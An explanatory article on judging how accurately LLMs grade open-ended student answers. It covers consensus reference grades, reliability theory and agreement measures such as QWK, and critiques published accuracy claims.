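# How accurately large language models grade students' open-ended answers, measured against consensus grades

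## Open answers, LLM graders and the consensus grade

Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Since ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, schools, universities and companies have tried using LLMs to grade students' written work, mostly to save time. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that grading one long exam in a large course takes hundreds of grader-hours. Researchers usually measure a model's accuracy by comparing its grades with those people gave to the same answers. But people disagree about grades, so if a model gives an essay 14 and a human marker gave it 12, either or both could be wrong.

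An open answer is one that a student writes without options to choose from. It can be a two-line calculation, a paragraph on how rain forms, a working computer program or a short story worth 40 marks. No answer key can list every acceptable open answer, and many answers earn only part of the marks, so someone has to read each one and decide how much credit it deserves. Markers usually work from a rubric, a set of written criteria for awarding points.

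### How an LLM grader works

An LLM grader is a model that receives the question, the grading instructions and a student's answer, and returns a grade. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) used a very simple version. GCSEs are the exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. For each answer to a mock exam, a program sent the model one message containing the question, the mark scheme (the British name for a rubric), the student's answer and a one-line instruction to mark it and return a whole number in a fixed format. One question was to find the highest common factor of 84 and 126. The mark scheme gave one mark for a correct method, such as breaking either number into primes, and one for the answer, 42. The student had drawn factor trees on the screen and circled 42. The program attached a picture of the handwriting,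 and the model returned 2 out of 2, the same mark both examiners had given.

A language model produces a grade the way it produces any other text, by computing a probability for each possible next piece of text and picking one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is, and graders mostly run at zero, which makes the output nearly repeatable. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) instead averaged the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gave each. This can yield a grade such as 3.4 where picking one digit would return a 3.

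Most studies put more into the prompt (the text sent to the model) than Fox and colleagues did. Habibullah and colleagues graded a programming exam in computer vision, and their prompts contained the question, the rubric, a model solution, general grading guidelines, a list of every item that could earn points, and the student's code. The model returned a score, any bonus points and a written reason. Each question had its own prompt, and a program added up the scores to a total out of 35. The prompts were about 22,000 characters long, and half to two thirds of that was reference material that was the same for every student.

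Studies also differ in whether they give the grader a model solution. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-referenceability determines LLM-as-a-judge validity across physics assessment formats*, tested LLM grading of physics answers with no solution in the prompt, with a correct one, and with a deliberately false one, to see how much the grader relied on it. Jukiewicz (2025), in *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment*, told the LLM to solve the programming task itself, compare its solution with the student's, and then answer "correct", "almost correct" or "incorrect", which counted as 1, 0.5 or 0 points. This saves the teacher some work, but an LLM that gets the task wrong compares the student's answer with a wrong solution.

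Other prompts include course material. The template in *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026), written for school economics, includes the syllabus, descriptions of the performance bands, some answers with their marks, and an instruction to identify which learning outcomes the question tests before giving a mark. Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Ended High-Stakes Examinations with LLMs*, wanted the model to grade by the textbook, but their source material came to 1.27 million characters, so their program cut it into passages and put the five most similar to the student's answer into each prompt. The program then graded every answer five times and kept the most frequent grade.

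An LLM grader is a model together with a prompt and a procedure, and an accuracy figure applies to the whole combination. Prompts vary widely even within one project. *AI in University Assessment* reports on OPRAISE, a study of psychology essays at three British universities. The study's simplest prompt told the model only that it was an experienced examiner at the university in question. The fullest added the rubric and the expected spread of marks, and required the model to give reasons before the mark.

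Automated scoring dates back to the 1960s, when Ellis Page built Project Essay Grade, which counted features such as words and sentence length and used linear regression to predict the score a human would give. The Intelligent Essay Assessor of the 1990s added a statistical measure of what an essay was about, and from the 2010s neural networks learned their own features from the text. Even early systems agreed fairly well with people. *Characteristics of hand and machine-assigned scores to college students' answers* (2008) found that two human readers usually correlated only slightly better with each other than with the machine, although on the argument essay of the GRE (an American test for graduate admission) the correlation between humans was 0.19 higher. All these systems had to be trained on hand-scored essays, often a new set for each question. An LLM grader needs few or none, and its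 grading standard comes from the prompt. However, *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) cites studies from 2023 to 2025 in which the older trained systems still performed better when they had enough essays to train on. This may be partly because a trained system can learn the habits of the same markers who supply the test grades.

### Where the reference grade comes from

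The reference grade is the grade a study compares with the model's grade. It is a consensus grade if several graders contributed to it, by averaging, discussion, adjudication or a vote. Researchers do not always describe their graders fully. In *Advances in Auto-Grading with Large Language Models*, Fredrick Eneye, Ijezue and colleagues (2025) sorted the human graders in 30 studies by type, from experts to novices, and needed an "unspecified" category.

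The easiest reference grade to obtain is one teacher's mark. It has the advantage that in many courses it is also the grade the student would have received. But it reflects everything particular to that teacher, including general severity and tiredness near the end of the pile. With only one mark per answer, researchers cannot estimate how large those effects are, so they cannot tell whether a disagreement with the model comes from the teacher or the model.

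Having two markers grade independently provides a mean, in which their errors partly cancel, and a human–human baseline for how closely people agree on the same answers. Fox and colleagues had two examiners for each of 32,534 answers, and Habibullah and colleagues had 20 graders in ten fixed pairs. The mean can be a grade that neither marker thought right, such as a 6 when one gives 4 and the other 8. In the computer vision exam, the average gap between the two graders ranged from 0.85 points out of 35 in the closest pair to 3.55 in the most divided, so the apparent difficulty of agreeing with humans depended heavily on which humans were used. Fox and colleagues likewise warn that two examiners can't represent all examiners.

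Adjudication adds a rule for large disagreements. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) describes the rule in Estonia, where two markers grade each essay blind, the grade is their mean, and a third marker reads the essay if they differ by more than 30%. In 2023, 5.5% of 7,220 essays needed a third reading, as did 8.5% of 7,672 in 2024, and a handful needed a fourth. The rule therefore protects well against outlying grades, but more than nine in ten essays still receive a plain mean of two marks, which can differ by up to 30%.

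The reference grade also depends on how the raters' marks are combined. The most used benchmark in essay scoring, ASAP (the Automated Student Assessment Prize, from a 2012 competition), has eight sets of school essays with two raters each. Uto notes that in five of the sets the official score is either the lower or the higher of the two ratings. When it is the higher, the reference is on average above the level the raters would agree on in the long run, so a grader with no error would look strict. If errors follow a normal curve, the gap is a bit more than half of one rater's typical error. Uto recalculated those scores as means for this kind of reason, since the theory of averaged marks doesn't cover a maximum.

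Discussion among markers has a different weakness, which is that it raises agreement whether or not it improves anyone's judgement. Narayanan worked with a set of news summaries that three experts rated twice, the second time when they could see each other's first scores. Their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71 on an index where 1 is perfect. Some of that rise may come from corrected mistakes and some from deference, but the two can't be separated using these figures.

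Official marks after several rounds of review are the most carefully made references in the literature. In Finland's matriculation exam, which Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra used, teachers give a preliminary mark, then a team of examiners called censors anonymously sets the final mark under a chairperson. This final mark is the one that counts for the student, who can object and have two more censors recheck it. Official marks usually come without a record of how they were reached. The researchers received only the answers and final marks, so they had no human–human baseline for the same answers and relied on other studies for how much markers vary. A related study, *Generative AI in assessing written responses of geography exams* (Jauhiainen, Garagorry Guerra and colleagues, 2025), compared models with both the official marks and two additional human experts. This is a sensible way to combine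 the authority of official marks with an estimate of human marking error.

The consensus grade can also be the majority grade of several models, with no human graders. This is cheap and shows whether one model grades differently from the rest, but any mistake the models share ends up in the consensus. In Jukiewicz's study, 18 models agreed closely with their own consensus but only moderately with the teachers.

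### What averaging does to a mark

The argument for a consensus grade comes from classical test theory, which treats every mark as a true score plus an error. The true score is the average mark the answer would get if every qualified marker graded it. The error is the difference between that average and the mark one marker gives on one occasion. Reliability is the share of the variation in marks that comes from true scores. It ranges from 0, when all the variation is error, to 1, when none of it is. If two markers' errors are independent and equally variable, the correlation between their marks equals the reliability of either one's marks.

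Say two markers correlate at 0.6. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k markers, where r is the correlation between any two of them:

reliability of the mean = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For two markers that is 1.2 / 1.6, or 0.75. Five markers would reach 0.88 and ten would reach 0.94, so adding a second marker raises the figure far more than adding a tenth.

The reliability of the reference grades limits how closely any grader can correlate with them. Because the reference contains noise, even a perfect grader, one that always returns the true score, would have a correlation with it equal to the square root of the reference's reliability. With a reliability of 0.6 for one marker and 0.75 for the mean of two, that correlation would be about 0.77 and 0.87 respectively. Somebody who tested the perfect grader against a single teacher would therefore report 0.77, and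 readers would probably consider it decent but flawed.

Uto derives approximately the same ceiling for quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), an agreement score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, provided the grader's marks have the same mean and spread as the reference. In a simulation on a scale from 0 to 10, with marker errors of about 2 points, the perfect grader scored 0.89 against the mean of two markers, while the two markers scored 0.68 against each other.

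How much this matters depends on the material. The graders of the computer vision exam correlated with each other at 0.87, so by the formulas a perfect grader would correlate at 0.93 with one of them and 0.96 with their mean, which leaves little to gain. The ceiling matters more for essays. On ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English, Uto finds an average QWK of 0.50 between two raters and a ceiling of 0.82.

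All of this assumes that the markers' errors are independent, which is the weakest assumption in the theory. If both markers are too generous to long essays, averaging their grades doesn't remove that bias. Uto notes that the real ceiling for an ideal grader is then lower than the formula predicts. A model that is also too generous to long essays would therefore agree more closely with the consensus grade because of its bias.

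### A fair comparison with human markers

In a common test, a model is at "human level" if its grades are as close to the consensus as two humans' grades are to each other. This test favours the model, because its grades are compared with an average, which is less noisy than one human's grades.

Suppose each marker's error has a standard deviation of one unit and the errors are independent, so their variances add. The gap between two markers then has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1), or 1.41 units. The mean of two markers has an error variance of one half, so the gap between that mean and a third grader who is exactly as noisy as a human has a standard deviation of √(1 + ½), or 1.22 units. The third grader therefore looks about 13% closer to the mean than the two markers are to each other, although it is no more accurate than they are.

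Some comparisons make the opposite and worse mistake of measuring each human against a consensus that includes that human's own mark. The gap is then 0.71 units, half the distance between the two markers. The table compares the cases, again assuming that two markers correlate at 0.6.

| Who is compared with what | Typical gap (units of one marker's error) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One human with another human | 1.41 | 0.60 |
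| A grader as noisy as a human, with the mean of two humans | 1.22 | 0.67 |
| A perfect grader with one human | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| A perfect grader with the mean of two humans | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| A human with a mean that includes their own mark | 0.71 | 0.89 |

In the last two rows, an ordinary marker whose own mark is included in the mean appears as accurate as a perfect grader and has a slightly higher correlation, so that baseline would be hard for any model to match.

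Real marks roughly match the theoretical prediction. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) uses 140 recordings of second-language speech, each scored by 80 trained raters. The recordings are speech rather than writing, but it is rare for any response to have so many raters. The correlation between two raters' scores was only 0.39 on average. The correlation between one rater's scores and the 80-rater consensus was 0.57 to 0.62, depending on the criterion, compared with a predicted √0.39, or 0.62.

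On the computer vision exam, how the models compare with humans depends on the baseline. The two human graders differed by 2.61 points out of 35 on average, and six combinations of model and prompt came closer than that to the graders' mean. Habibullah and colleagues say this comparison favours the AI, and they ran a paired retest with the model as a third grader. Three of the six, all Gemini models, still did better than a human, and the other three did about as well as one. The 13% rule gives nearly the same result. If errors are roughly normal, a third human should be about 2.26 points from the mean, and the two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were 2.25 and 2.43 points from it.

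Uto's figures include a similar case from essay scoring. A scorer built on BERT, an older language model, had an average QWK of 0.54 against the raters' averaged scores on ELLIPSE, compared with 0.50 between two raters. The scorer was still less accurate than a single human rater, because a grader exactly as noisy as a human would get 0.58 against the same averaged scores.

There are several ways to make the comparison fair. Uto computes what a human-like grader would score against the consensus and uses that number as the benchmark. Fox and colleagues avoid the mean by comparing graders only in pairs. They measure the model's agreement with each of the two examiners, average the two figures, and compare the result with the agreement between the examiners. With three or more markers, a study can leave each human out in turn and compare both that human and the model with the mean of the others.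 With only two, the "mean of the others" would just be the other marker's grade. Narayanan computes the human part of this comparison.

### When good markers disagree

Classical test theory treats every departure from the average as an error. That fits a marker who misread a line or added up wrongly, but it applies less clearly to two experts who read the same essay with care and value different things in it. Narayanan cites a line of research that treats this kind of disagreement as information rather than noise. If half the markers reward originality and the other half reward coverage, the mean represents neither view, and a grader that matches it exactly agrees with none of the markers.

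Rubrics often leave room for this on purpose. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) gives the official rules for grading Thai bar exam essays on a 10-point scale. An answer that reaches the wrong conclusion gets 1 or 2 points if its reasoning is "somewhat acceptable" and 2 to 4 if its reasoning is "good". Two examiners can both follow these rules and give the same answer different scores, such as 2 and 4. Examiners use their training and experience to decide what the rules leave open.

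Agreement among markers doesn't show what they are measuring, either. Narayanan had a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family rate 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 and compared its ratings with those of two human panels. The model's ratings correlated at 0.55 with the average of three experts and at 0.04 with the average of five crowdworkers. Yet each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with those of the rest of the panel, and on coherence, for example, the reliability of the crowdworkers' mean was 0.83, against 0.79 for the experts. The crowdworkers were consistently rating something different from what the experts were rating. Narayanan could not identify the cause, and the study used summaries rather than student answers. But the same problem applies to grading, where high reliability doesn't make up for using the wrong markers or giving them the wrong instructions.

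The OPRAISE project's report acknowledges that markers of long essays never agree perfectly, often because of "legitimate differences in academic judgement". It still uses their marks as the benchmark because academic judgement is "a socially accepted gold standard" in higher education. I have found no better benchmark in the literature.

 

No instrument measures an essay's real worth independently of examiners' judgements, and universities already award degrees on those judgements. On this view, a model grades accurately when it gives the mark that qualified examiners would have agreed on under their own procedures. Where examiners differ for good reasons, a model that differs from them by about as much is not necessarily wrong.

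## Exact agreement, within-one agreement and the other measures

To compare a grader's marks with the reference grades, researchers have to summarize hundreds of pairs of marks in a few numbers. Several measures are common, and the choice between them can reverse the ranking of two graders, as an invented exam shows.

Suppose 100 students each write one answer, marked from 0 to 5. In the reference grades, 5 students get 0, 15 get 1, 30 get 2, 30 get 3, 15 get 4 and 5 get 5, so the average is 2.5. Real reference grades contain some error, but assume these contain none. Three graders then mark the same answers.

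Grader A gives everyone a 3 without reading anything. Grader B gets 56 answers right, misses 36 by one grade and misses 8 by two. B is too high as often as too low, and awards each grade exactly as often as the reference does. Grader C marks one grade too low every time, except on the five answers worth 0, which can't go lower. This table gives one set of marks that fits the description of B:

| Reference grade | B gives 0 | B gives 1 | B gives 2 | B gives 3 | B gives 4 | B gives 5 |
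|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 18 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 18 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

A teacher should choose B or C rather than A. B is better if the teacher has to use the marks as they stand. C is better if the teacher has time to check a few answers first, because adding one grade to each of C's marks makes 95 of the 100 correct.

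### Counting matches

In the formulas below, x is the grader's mark for an answer, r is the reference grade and n is the number of answers.

exact agreement = (number of answers where x = r) / n

within-one agreement = (number of answers where x and r differ by 0 or 1) / n

Grader A, which does not read the answers, has 30% exact agreement and 75% within-one agreement. Grader B has 56% exact agreement and 92% within-one agreement. Grader C has 100% within-one agreement, the highest of the three, even though it almost never gives the exact grade (5%).

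Within-one agreement is still a reasonable measure, because careful human markers often differ by one grade and a teacher may only want to know how often a mark is badly wrong. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), a study of graduate students' essays in English as a second language, treats exact and within-one agreement as cases of one measure, agreement within k points, with k set to 0 for exact agreement and 1 for within-one. The study uses k = 1 partly because its human assessors were often inconsistent by a point.

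Many papers write "adjacent agreement" instead of "within-one agreement", and the term has at least three meanings. In *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026), it includes exact matches and marks one point away. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), it means within three marks on a percentage scale. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the state's school tests, puts exact matches in a separate column, so "adjacent" covers only marks one point away. By that definition, B's adjacent agreement is 36%, not 92%.

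Neither exact nor within-one agreement corrects for matches that happen by chance. If someone shuffled B's marks randomly among the students, about 23% would still match exactly and 62% would still be within one grade. Guessing can be even more accurate on real essay sets. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2021) reports that giving every essay the most common score can produce an accuracy of 60% or more.

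### Size and direction of the errors

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gap between the two marks. Signed bias is the same average with the plus and minus signs kept, so errors in opposite directions cancel.

MAE = (sum of |x − r|) / n

signed bias = (sum of (x − r)) / n

A has an MAE of 1.0 grade and a bias of +0.5, B has 0.52 and 0, and C has 0.95 and −0.95. A and C have similar MAEs, but C's bias is as large as its MAE, which means that all its errors go in the same direction and a simple adjustment will remove most of the error. B's bias of 0 means that the class average is right, but individual grades can still be wrong, as when a student who deserved a 4 gets a 2.

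An MAE of half a mark is large on a 0–2 scale but small on a percentage scale, so it helps to divide the MAE by the marks available. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) does this separately for each marking criterion. The Texas Education Agency divides the bias by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the marks are. The result is called the standardized mean difference, and for C it is −0.82, which is very large.

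MAE can also be low for a grader that can't tell good work from bad, as *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) points out. The spread of the marks helps to expose such a grader. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) compares the standard deviation of the model's marks with that of the human consensus to detect score compression, where the model's marks are less spread out than the consensus marks. In the invented exam, the standard deviation is 1.20 for the reference grades, 1.12 for C's marks and 0 for A's.

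### Correcting for chance

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure that subtracts the agreement two raters would reach by luck. Cohen's kappa is

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the exact agreement observed and Pe is the exact agreement expected by chance. To find Pe, multiply the share of answers that the reference puts at each grade by the share that the grader puts there, then add up the products. For B this is 0.05² + 0.15² + 0.30² + 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.05², or 0.23. Kappa is then (0.56 − 0.23) / (1 − 0.23), or 0.43. A gets exactly 0, since giving everyone a 3 is no better than chance, and C gets −0.18.

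Plain kappa counts a mark that is one grade off as a complete failure, the same as one that is five grades off. Cohen's weighted kappa of 1968 charges more for bigger gaps. The usual version in essay scoring is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which *How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?* (2025) writes out in full:

QWK = 1 − (sum of w × O) / (sum of w × E), with w = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

Here O is the number of answers that got grade i from one rater and grade j from the other, E is the number that would get this pair by chance, and N is the number of grades on the scale. On the 0–5 scale, the penalty is 1/25 for a one-grade gap, 4/25 for a two-grade gap, and 1 for a five-grade gap.

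The (N − 1)² appears above and below the line and cancels, which leaves a simpler way to calculate QWK:

QWK = 1 − (average squared gap) / (average squared gap if the marks were paired at random)

The random figure is the variance of the reference grades (the square of their standard deviation), plus the variance of the grader's marks, plus the square of the bias. For B, the average squared gap is (36 × 1 + 8 × 4) / 100 = 0.68 and the random figure is 1.45 + 1.45 + 0 = 2.90, so QWK is 1 − 0.68 / 2.90 ≈ 0.77. For C, QWK is 1 − 0.95 / 3.60 ≈ 0.74. For A, the average squared gap and the random figure are both 1.70, so QWK is 0.

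Linear weighted kappa counts a two-grade gap as twice as large a disagreement as a one-grade gap, rather than four times as large. B's linear kappa is 0.61. The same 100 marks therefore have a kappa of 0.43, 0.61 or 0.77 depending on the weights, so readers need to know which weights a paper used to interpret its kappa.

### Putting students in order

Rank correlation compares the order in which two graders' marks place the students, regardless of the marks themselves. Spearman's version replaces each mark with the student's position in the class, gives tied students the average of their positions, and calculates the ordinary correlation between the two sets of positions. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) uses Kendall's tau, which compares the number of pairs of students that the two graders put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders.

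B's Spearman correlation is 0.73. C's is 0.998 rather than 1 only because C gives a 0 both to students who deserved 0 and to students who deserved 1. A's is undefined because A gives every student the same grade.

*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* combines the two ideas in a normalised QWK, which is QWK divided by the highest value it could reach if the same two sets of marks were paired in any order. B stays at 0.77 on this measure, while C rises to 1.00 because its marks are already in the best possible order. The gap between C's QWK and its normalised QWK shows how much of its disagreement comes from severity.

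| Measure | What it answers | A: everyone gets 3 | B: errors both ways | C: one grade low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | How often does the student get the reference grade? | 30% | 56% | 5% |
| Within-one agreement | How often is the mark at most one grade off? | 75% | 92% | 100% |
| MAE | How far off is a typical mark? | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Signed bias | Is the grader lenient or strict overall? | +0.50 | 0 | −0.95 |
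| Cohen's kappa | How much better than luck are the exact matches? | 0 | 0.43 | −0.18 |
| QWK | How much smaller are the squared errors than with random pairing? | 0 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Spearman correlation | Are the students in the right order? | undefined | 0.73 | 0.998 |

No single row is enough to choose a grader. QWK comes closest because A scores poorly on it, but B and C have almost the same QWK even though B gives the correct mark eleven times as often as C. The bias distinguishes B from C. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* uses both measures, counting a model as well aligned with human raters only if its QWK is near 1 and its bias is near 0.

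### Why QWK changes when the grader doesn't

QWK measures a grader's errors relative to the spread of the marks, so errors of the same size give a lower QWK when the marks vary less. For example, B's QWK would fall from 0.77 to 0.47 if its errors stayed the same size but the variance of each set of marks fell from 1.45 to 0.64.

*Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric* (Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, 2023) gives an example in which two raters mark three essays 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3, and their QWK is 0.50. If both raters give the last essay a 4 instead of a 3, QWK rises to 0.78, even though they still disagree about the same two essays by the same amount.

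Agreement scores also depend on how a study combines its raters' marks. Doewes and colleagues trained conventional essay scorers on the ASAP essays, the benchmark from the 2012 competition. On one essay question, QWK was 0.71 when the reference was the mean of two raters and 0.78 when it was their sum, while plain kappa fell from 0.53 to 0.35. A sum has roughly twice as many possible values as a mean rounded to a whole grade, so exact matches are rarer, which lowers plain kappa. But a one-point error is smaller relative to the longer scale, so it reduces QWK less.

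Texas provides a larger example, though its scoring engine is a system trained on hand-scored answers, not an LLM. On the "ideas" part of the grade 7 essay, which raters score from 0 to 3, the engine's two models matched individual raters exactly on 66% and 72% of essays, with QWKs of 0.82 and 0.86. The reported score adds two ratings together, and on the resulting 0 to 6 scale exact agreement fell to 56% while QWK rose to 0.91. Part of the rise in QWK is a real improvement, because adding two ratings cancels some of their noise. Even so, someone could report from the same essays that agreement fell by at least ten percentage points, using exact agreement, or that it rose, using QWK.

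Pooling questions can inflate QWK too. If 1-mark and 6-mark questions are pooled, any grader that knows each question's maximum will match some of the variation in marks without judging the answers. Fox and colleagues avoided this in their GCSE study by calculating QWK for each question and averaging the results, weighted by each question's maximum mark. They chose this weighting, they said, because a student's total is built up in the same way.

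Graders are harder to tell apart when most answers deserve the same grade. If 80 of 100 essays deserve a 3, 10 deserve a 2 and 10 deserve a 4, Grader A, which still gives every essay a 3, has 80% exact agreement, 100% within-one agreement, an MAE of 0.2 and no bias. A second grader that reads the essays and gets 80 right, 10 one grade too high and 10 one grade too low has the same four figures. Only their QWK differs. It is 0 for Grader A and 0.50 for the second grader, if the second grader's marks have the same spread as the reference grades.

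A QWK of 0.50 sounds poor for a grader who is never more than one grade off, and critics of QWK have a point here. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* reports within-one agreement beside QWK because both the human and the LLM marks bunched around their averages. But bunching also makes within-one agreement easy to get. Albatarni and Elsayed (2026), in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, show that QWK can be unstable or misleading with small datasets, uneven grades and different score ranges. They recommend variants of Gwet's AC2, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently and so isn't lowered by bunched marks. In the bunched class, however, AC2 with quadratic weights is 0.99 both for the grader that reads the essays and for the one that doesn't. A class with so little variety gives little evidence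 of a grader's skill, whichever coefficient is used. Doewes and colleagues' advice to look at the full table of marks seems safer.

### How wide the scale is

A tolerance of one grade covers a much larger share of a short scale than of a long one. On a 0–5 scale, one grade is a fifth of the range. On a 0–15 scale, two points are only about an eighth of the range, so agreement within two points on that scale is a stricter test than agreement within one grade on the 0–5 scale.

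The table gives the agreement between two people who each pick marks blindly, with every mark equally likely.

| Scale | Tolerance | Agreement from blind guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | one mark | 100% |
| 0–2 | one mark | 78% |
| 0–5 | one grade | 44% |
| 0–15 | two points | 29% |
| 0–100 | three marks | 7% |

Within-one agreement doesn't work for the scales at the top of the table. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading* notes that a one-mark tolerance is uninformative on a criterion worth one mark or less. On a 0–2 scale, a grader can miss only by giving a 0 in place of a 2 or the reverse, so a grader that gives every answer a 1 always scores 100%.

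Agreement between human raters also varies with the scale. In the spring 2024 reading and writing tests in Texas, pairs of human raters agreed exactly on an average of 94% of answers to the eight one-point questions and 76% of answers to the eight two-point questions. On the two parts of the essays, scored 0–3 and 0–2, their exact agreement ranged from 60% to 74%. An exact-agreement rate of 80% would therefore be well below the human rate for the one-point questions but above it for the two-point questions and the essays.

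### Cutting marks into classes

British universities usually mark out of 100 and sort the marks into degree classes: a First for 70 and above, an upper second for 60–69, a lower second for 50–59, a Third for 40–49 and a Fail below 40. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* reports how often the model and the human marker put work in the same class, as well as finer measures.

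Class agreement counts two marks as matching if they fall in the same grade class. Marks of 60 and 69 therefore match, but 69 and 70 do not, because a class boundary separates them. The top and bottom classes are wider, so 71 matches 95 and 5 matches 38.

How often a small error changes a student's class depends on how the marks are distributed. If marks between 40 and 79 are evenly spread, a grader that is always one mark low puts one student in ten in the wrong class, and one that is always five marks low puts half of them there. If most of the cohort has marks from 65 to 69, the same five-mark error will change few students' classes, but if most have 60 or 61, an error of two marks will put them in the wrong class. A grader that called everyone an upper second would also have high class agreement wherever most students get one. Class agreement is still worth reporting, since the class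 is often what students and employers care about, but it can't replace a measure of how large the errors are.

### Two claims about essay graders

*Can AI Provide Useful Holistic Essay Scoring?* (2024), by Tamara Tate and colleagues, is among the best-known early tests of ChatGPT as a grader. GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time, scored three batches of American secondary-school essays from 1 to 6. The researchers instructed it to pretend to be a teacher and described an essay that would earn a 6. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the results are useful here mainly for showing how the measures behave.

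| Essays | Reference grade | Exact | Within one | Kappa | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 493 history essays | average of human raters | 20% | 76% | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| 344 English essays | average of two raters | 19% | 83% | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| 949 essays from a public collection | single score | 42% | 89% | 0.22 | 0.52 |

Tate and colleagues' weights rise somewhat less steeply than those of QWK, so their weighted kappas aren't directly comparable with the QWKs above.

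Depending on the row and column of the table, the model matched the human grade a fifth of the time or came close to it nine times in ten. The 344 English essays show most clearly how a single measure can mislead. The model's average mark was 2.71 against the humans' 2.69, and 83% of its marks were within a point of theirs. But its weighted kappa was 0.23, so its marks only weakly reflected which essays the humans rated higher.

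Some of the difference in exact agreement comes from the reference grades. If one rater gave a 3 and the other a 4, the reference grade was their average, 3.5, which a model giving whole grades can't match. Two humans agreed exactly on 49% of the history essays, so perhaps a similar share of the averages were whole numbers. The model's exact matches on 20% of all the history essays would then be about 41% of the essays it could have matched, nearly the same as the 42% in the public collection. Half points also make within-one agreement stricter, because only two whole grades lie within a point of 3.5, while three lie within a point of 3.

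The human baseline for within-one agreement is less certain. The paper's tables put it at 74% for the history essays, and Tate and colleagues concluded that the model, at 89% on the public collection, did better than humans on this measure. But that compares results from different batches of essays. The paper also cites the original study of the history essays, in which two raters were within a point on 92% of 1,104 essays. The 92% figure is much more plausible, because if a quarter of the pairs had been two or more grades apart, the raters' weighted kappa would have been nearer 0.6 than the 0.79 that the paper reports. Against a baseline of 92%, the model does worse than the human raters in all three batches.

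The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, gave all three within-one rates from the study but reported that ChatGPT matched the human score exactly "about 40 percent" of the time, which is true only of the public collection. The article did warn that vendors can report accuracy in flattering ways, and passed on Tate's advice to ask them for both the exact and the within-one rate on individual essays.

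In a letter published below that article, Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang of the testing organisation ETS described a run of the newer GPT-4o on over 12,000 essays from the same data. Its scores averaged 0.9 points below the human ones and matched them exactly only 30% of the time. This looks much like grader C. A newer model can have lower exact agreement because it is stricter, even if it is just as good at telling strong essays from weak ones. The two figures in the letter aren't enough to tell whether that is the case here.

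The other claim comes from a company about its own product. On November 9, 2026, CoGrader announced that its grader for STAAR, the Texas state tests, was within one point of the official score on 98.3% of 1,764 student responses. According to the press release, EdTech Chronicle's *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point* (2026), exact agreement was 80.4%, compared with 63% to 75% between two trained human raters.

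Many of these responses weren't essays, despite the headline. The within-one rate was 99.7% on short answers and 96.0% on essays, so if the 98.3% is a simple average, about three fifths of the responses must have been short answers. CoGrader's product page *AI STAAR SCR Grader* gives the scales as 0–2 for short answers and 0–5 for essays. The 99.7% therefore shows only that the grader almost never confused a 0 with a 2, so the 96.0% on essays is more informative.

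CoGrader's founder, Gil Flores, defended the measure by saying that the state's own standard for two human raters is agreement within one point. The state does accept essay scores that are one point apart, on each of the two parts separately. But the Texas Education Agency's rules for 2024 send any short answer in reading or writing to an expert if the two raters differ at all.

The exact-agreement rate of 80.4% is the more impressive figure, because the state's 2024 baselines suggest that human raters would probably have agreed exactly on only a little over 70% of a similar mixture of two-point answers and essays. The main doubt is about the test responses, which came from the state's released scoring guides and rater-training materials. The grader's prompt also uses released scoring guides as examples, so the comparison is fair only if CoGrader kept the test responses out of those examples,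 which the press release doesn't address. Guides may also contain clearer examples of each score than ordinary student answers would. The release gives no kappa, bias or confidence interval, though with 1,764 responses the interval around 98.3% would be narrow, from about 97.6% to 98.8%.

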